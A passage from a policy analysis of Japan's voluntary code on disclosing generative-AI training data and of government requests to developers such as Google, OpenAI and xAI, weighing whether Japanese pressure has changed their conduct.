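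Google followed Principle 1 and declined the other two. It said that disclosure by web address didn't reflect current technical reality, because a model doesn't store its training data or the addresses the data came from. It added that it had no reliable way to tell outsiders whether a given page had been used, and that answering might expose trade secrets or security information.

The argument about storage is weaker than it sounds. Copyright owners would be asking about the training data, which a developer can search if it kept a copy or a log, whatever the finished model contains. Google's argument about reliability is stronger, because its datasets are enormous and a page may enter them through several routes. But SB Intuitions, a much smaller developer, agreed to answer both kinds of question within limits it considers reasonable, depending on its records, so some developers can evidently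 give partial answers.

ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, also declined Principles 2 and 3, saying it doesn't hold the addresses its training data came from. ABEJA and ten other companies had already objected to the draft in April, arguing that the European Union's AI Act contains nothing like those two principles. The government kept both principles. Its December 2025 draft had cited the EU Act in its statement of purpose, but the final version did not.

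These filings give little support to FPF's argument that reputation matters especially to Japanese companies. The Japanese company SB Intuitions accepted more than Google did, but ABEJA, also Japanese, refused the same principles that Google did.

The filings also don't show that any developer changed how it trains models. Google's disclosure describes Google-Extended, a control that lets website owners keep their pages out of some AI training. Google introduced it in 2023, three years before the code. Google's account of what it was already doing is useful to copyright owners, but it doesn't describe a new safeguard.

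#### Whether a list can put pressure on anyone

Officials don't check whether the businesses that file have told the truth. Before adding a business to the list, staff confirm only that it is operating and that its disclosure is online, according to the Cabinet Office's filing form.

The list is also an odd way to shame companies, because it names those that took part and leaves readers to notice who is missing. The code advises people to "refrain from immediately criticizing" a business merely because it left some items undisclosed. That is fair to companies with genuine secrets, but it discourages quick use of criticism, the code's only sanction.

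One of its stricter provisions has the same problem. A business with no system for answering inquiries has to say when it will have one. Google gave no date. It could reply that it was explaining why such a system wouldn't work, and nobody has the job of deciding whether that reply is good enough.

Much of the criticism concerns who will volunteer. Brinsa (2026), in *AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title*, expects the companies with the cleanest data to volunteer and those with the most to hide to stay away. Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Draft Principle Code for Generative AI* reports that industry groups make a related complaint, that companies that comply bear the costs while their rivals carry on as before. Amber V found that many Japanese users doubted big foreign developers would comply without a legal penalty.

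The strongest argument for the code is that buyers will enforce it. Masayuki Watanabe's *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード セミナー資料* (2026), a law firm's briefing for company lawyers, warns that businesses can't ignore the code because customers and trading partners can see on the public list who has responded. In the Cabinet Office's summary of 2,161 comments on the draft, one commenter hoped that companies would use the disclosures when choosing an AI supplier.

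This could work for copyright, because a publisher or games studio that uses AI might itself face a claim over what the model produces, which gives it a reason to ask where the training data came from. It has much less reason to ask whether the model could help someone attack a power station.

Other commenters wanted the code to be binding from the start, or wanted the government to begin work on a law if enough companies failed to follow it. The digital minister made a milder promise three days before filings opened, saying that officials would follow up on the responses and update the code as needed.

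### Why the timing doesn't settle the cause

In the Sora and Grok cases, the developer announced its main change before a minister criticised it publicly, so that criticism cannot have prompted the change. The expectation of criticism could still have influenced the developers. OpenAI may have expected trouble from the Japanese government when it saw how many clips used Japanese characters. It may equally have planned better controls before the launch and brought the announcement forward.

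Even if the timing had fit Japanese influence better, two scandals of this kind would reveal very little about whether Japan's requests matter. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a developer facing an international scandal fixes its product quickly 90% of the time if Japan's requests matter to it, and 80% of the time if they don't. Each quick fix then multiplies the odds that Japan's requests matter by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Someone who began with even odds would be only 56% confident after two quick fixes, and 76% after ten.

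A case in which only Japan complained would be much stronger evidence that its requests matter. If a developer would comply half the time when Japan's requests matter, and would make the same change one time in ten when they don't, a single case of compliance would multiply the odds that they matter by five, raising confidence from 50% to 83%.

Google's filing is the strongest evidence that a Japanese request changed a large developer's conduct. No other government had asked for a disclosure under the Japanese code, and Google filed on the first possible day, so Japan almost certainly caused the filing. But the EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, so Google probably had much of the material already and could file with little extra work.

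A change made only in Japan would also be good evidence that Japanese guidance works. Pressure from London or Jakarta could explain a worldwide restriction on Grok, but not one that applied only to Japanese users. Officials who want to know whether their guidance works should look for these local changes, even though worldwide ones protect more people.

The record leaves out private requests, and it isn't clear whether this makes Japan's requests look more or less effective than they were. A developer that fixed a fault after a phone call from the Cabinet Office has no reason to announce it, so the record probably misses some successes. It also misses some failures, because the government hasn't named the businesses that refused to cooperate with its Article 16 inquiries.

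The same uncertainty applies to cyberattacks, the risk that now worries the government most. Project YATA-Shield, its public response to Claude Mythos, left the work of defence to potential victims. Officials may also have asked developers to limit their models' hacking abilities. They would have had good reason to ask privately while Japanese banks were waiting for access.

### Whether any developer made a costly decision

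In none of these four cases is a developer known to have postponed a model, spent months on further tests or retrained a model. OpenAI offered copyright owners more control, xAI restricted an image tool, and Google published a document. The weak form of the claim covers easy changes like these. OpenAI's promises to Australia, which included more monitoring during training, went further than anything a developer publicly offered Japan.

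But the Japanese government hardly asked for costly changes. The privacy commission's request to filter sensitive information came closest, because it concerned training, but its result is unknown. CODA's demand about training would have been expensive, but it came from copyright owners, not the government. The record therefore can't show that a frontier developer would refuse a Japanese request to delay a release. Google's filing is a small warning, though. When the code went beyond describing practices and called for answers to questions about individual pages, Google publicly declined on the first day, and the government had no further step to take.

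| Case | Who asked, and under what power | Was the developer named? | What changed, and when | Reach of the change | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and personal data, 2023 | Privacy commission, under data protection law | Yes, on 2 June | Setting to keep chats out of training, over five weeks before the warning; response on sensitive data unknown | Worldwide | Italy's order against ChatGPT |
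| OpenAI's Sora 2, 2025 | Cabinet Office, by informal request | Yes, on 10 October | More control for rights holders, promised two days before the request | Apparently worldwide | Film studios, Japanese publishers and the risk of lawsuits |
| xAI's Grok, 2026 | Cabinet Office, by informal request | Yes, on 16 January | Limits on editing images of real people, announced two days before the public criticism | Worldwide, with extra blocks where the images were illegal | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia; investigations in Britain and California |
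| Training-data code, 2026 | Cabinet Office, under a non-binding code | Only businesses that file | Google published an outline on the first day of filing but declined to answer about individual pages | Disclosure for Japan | EU disclosure rules |
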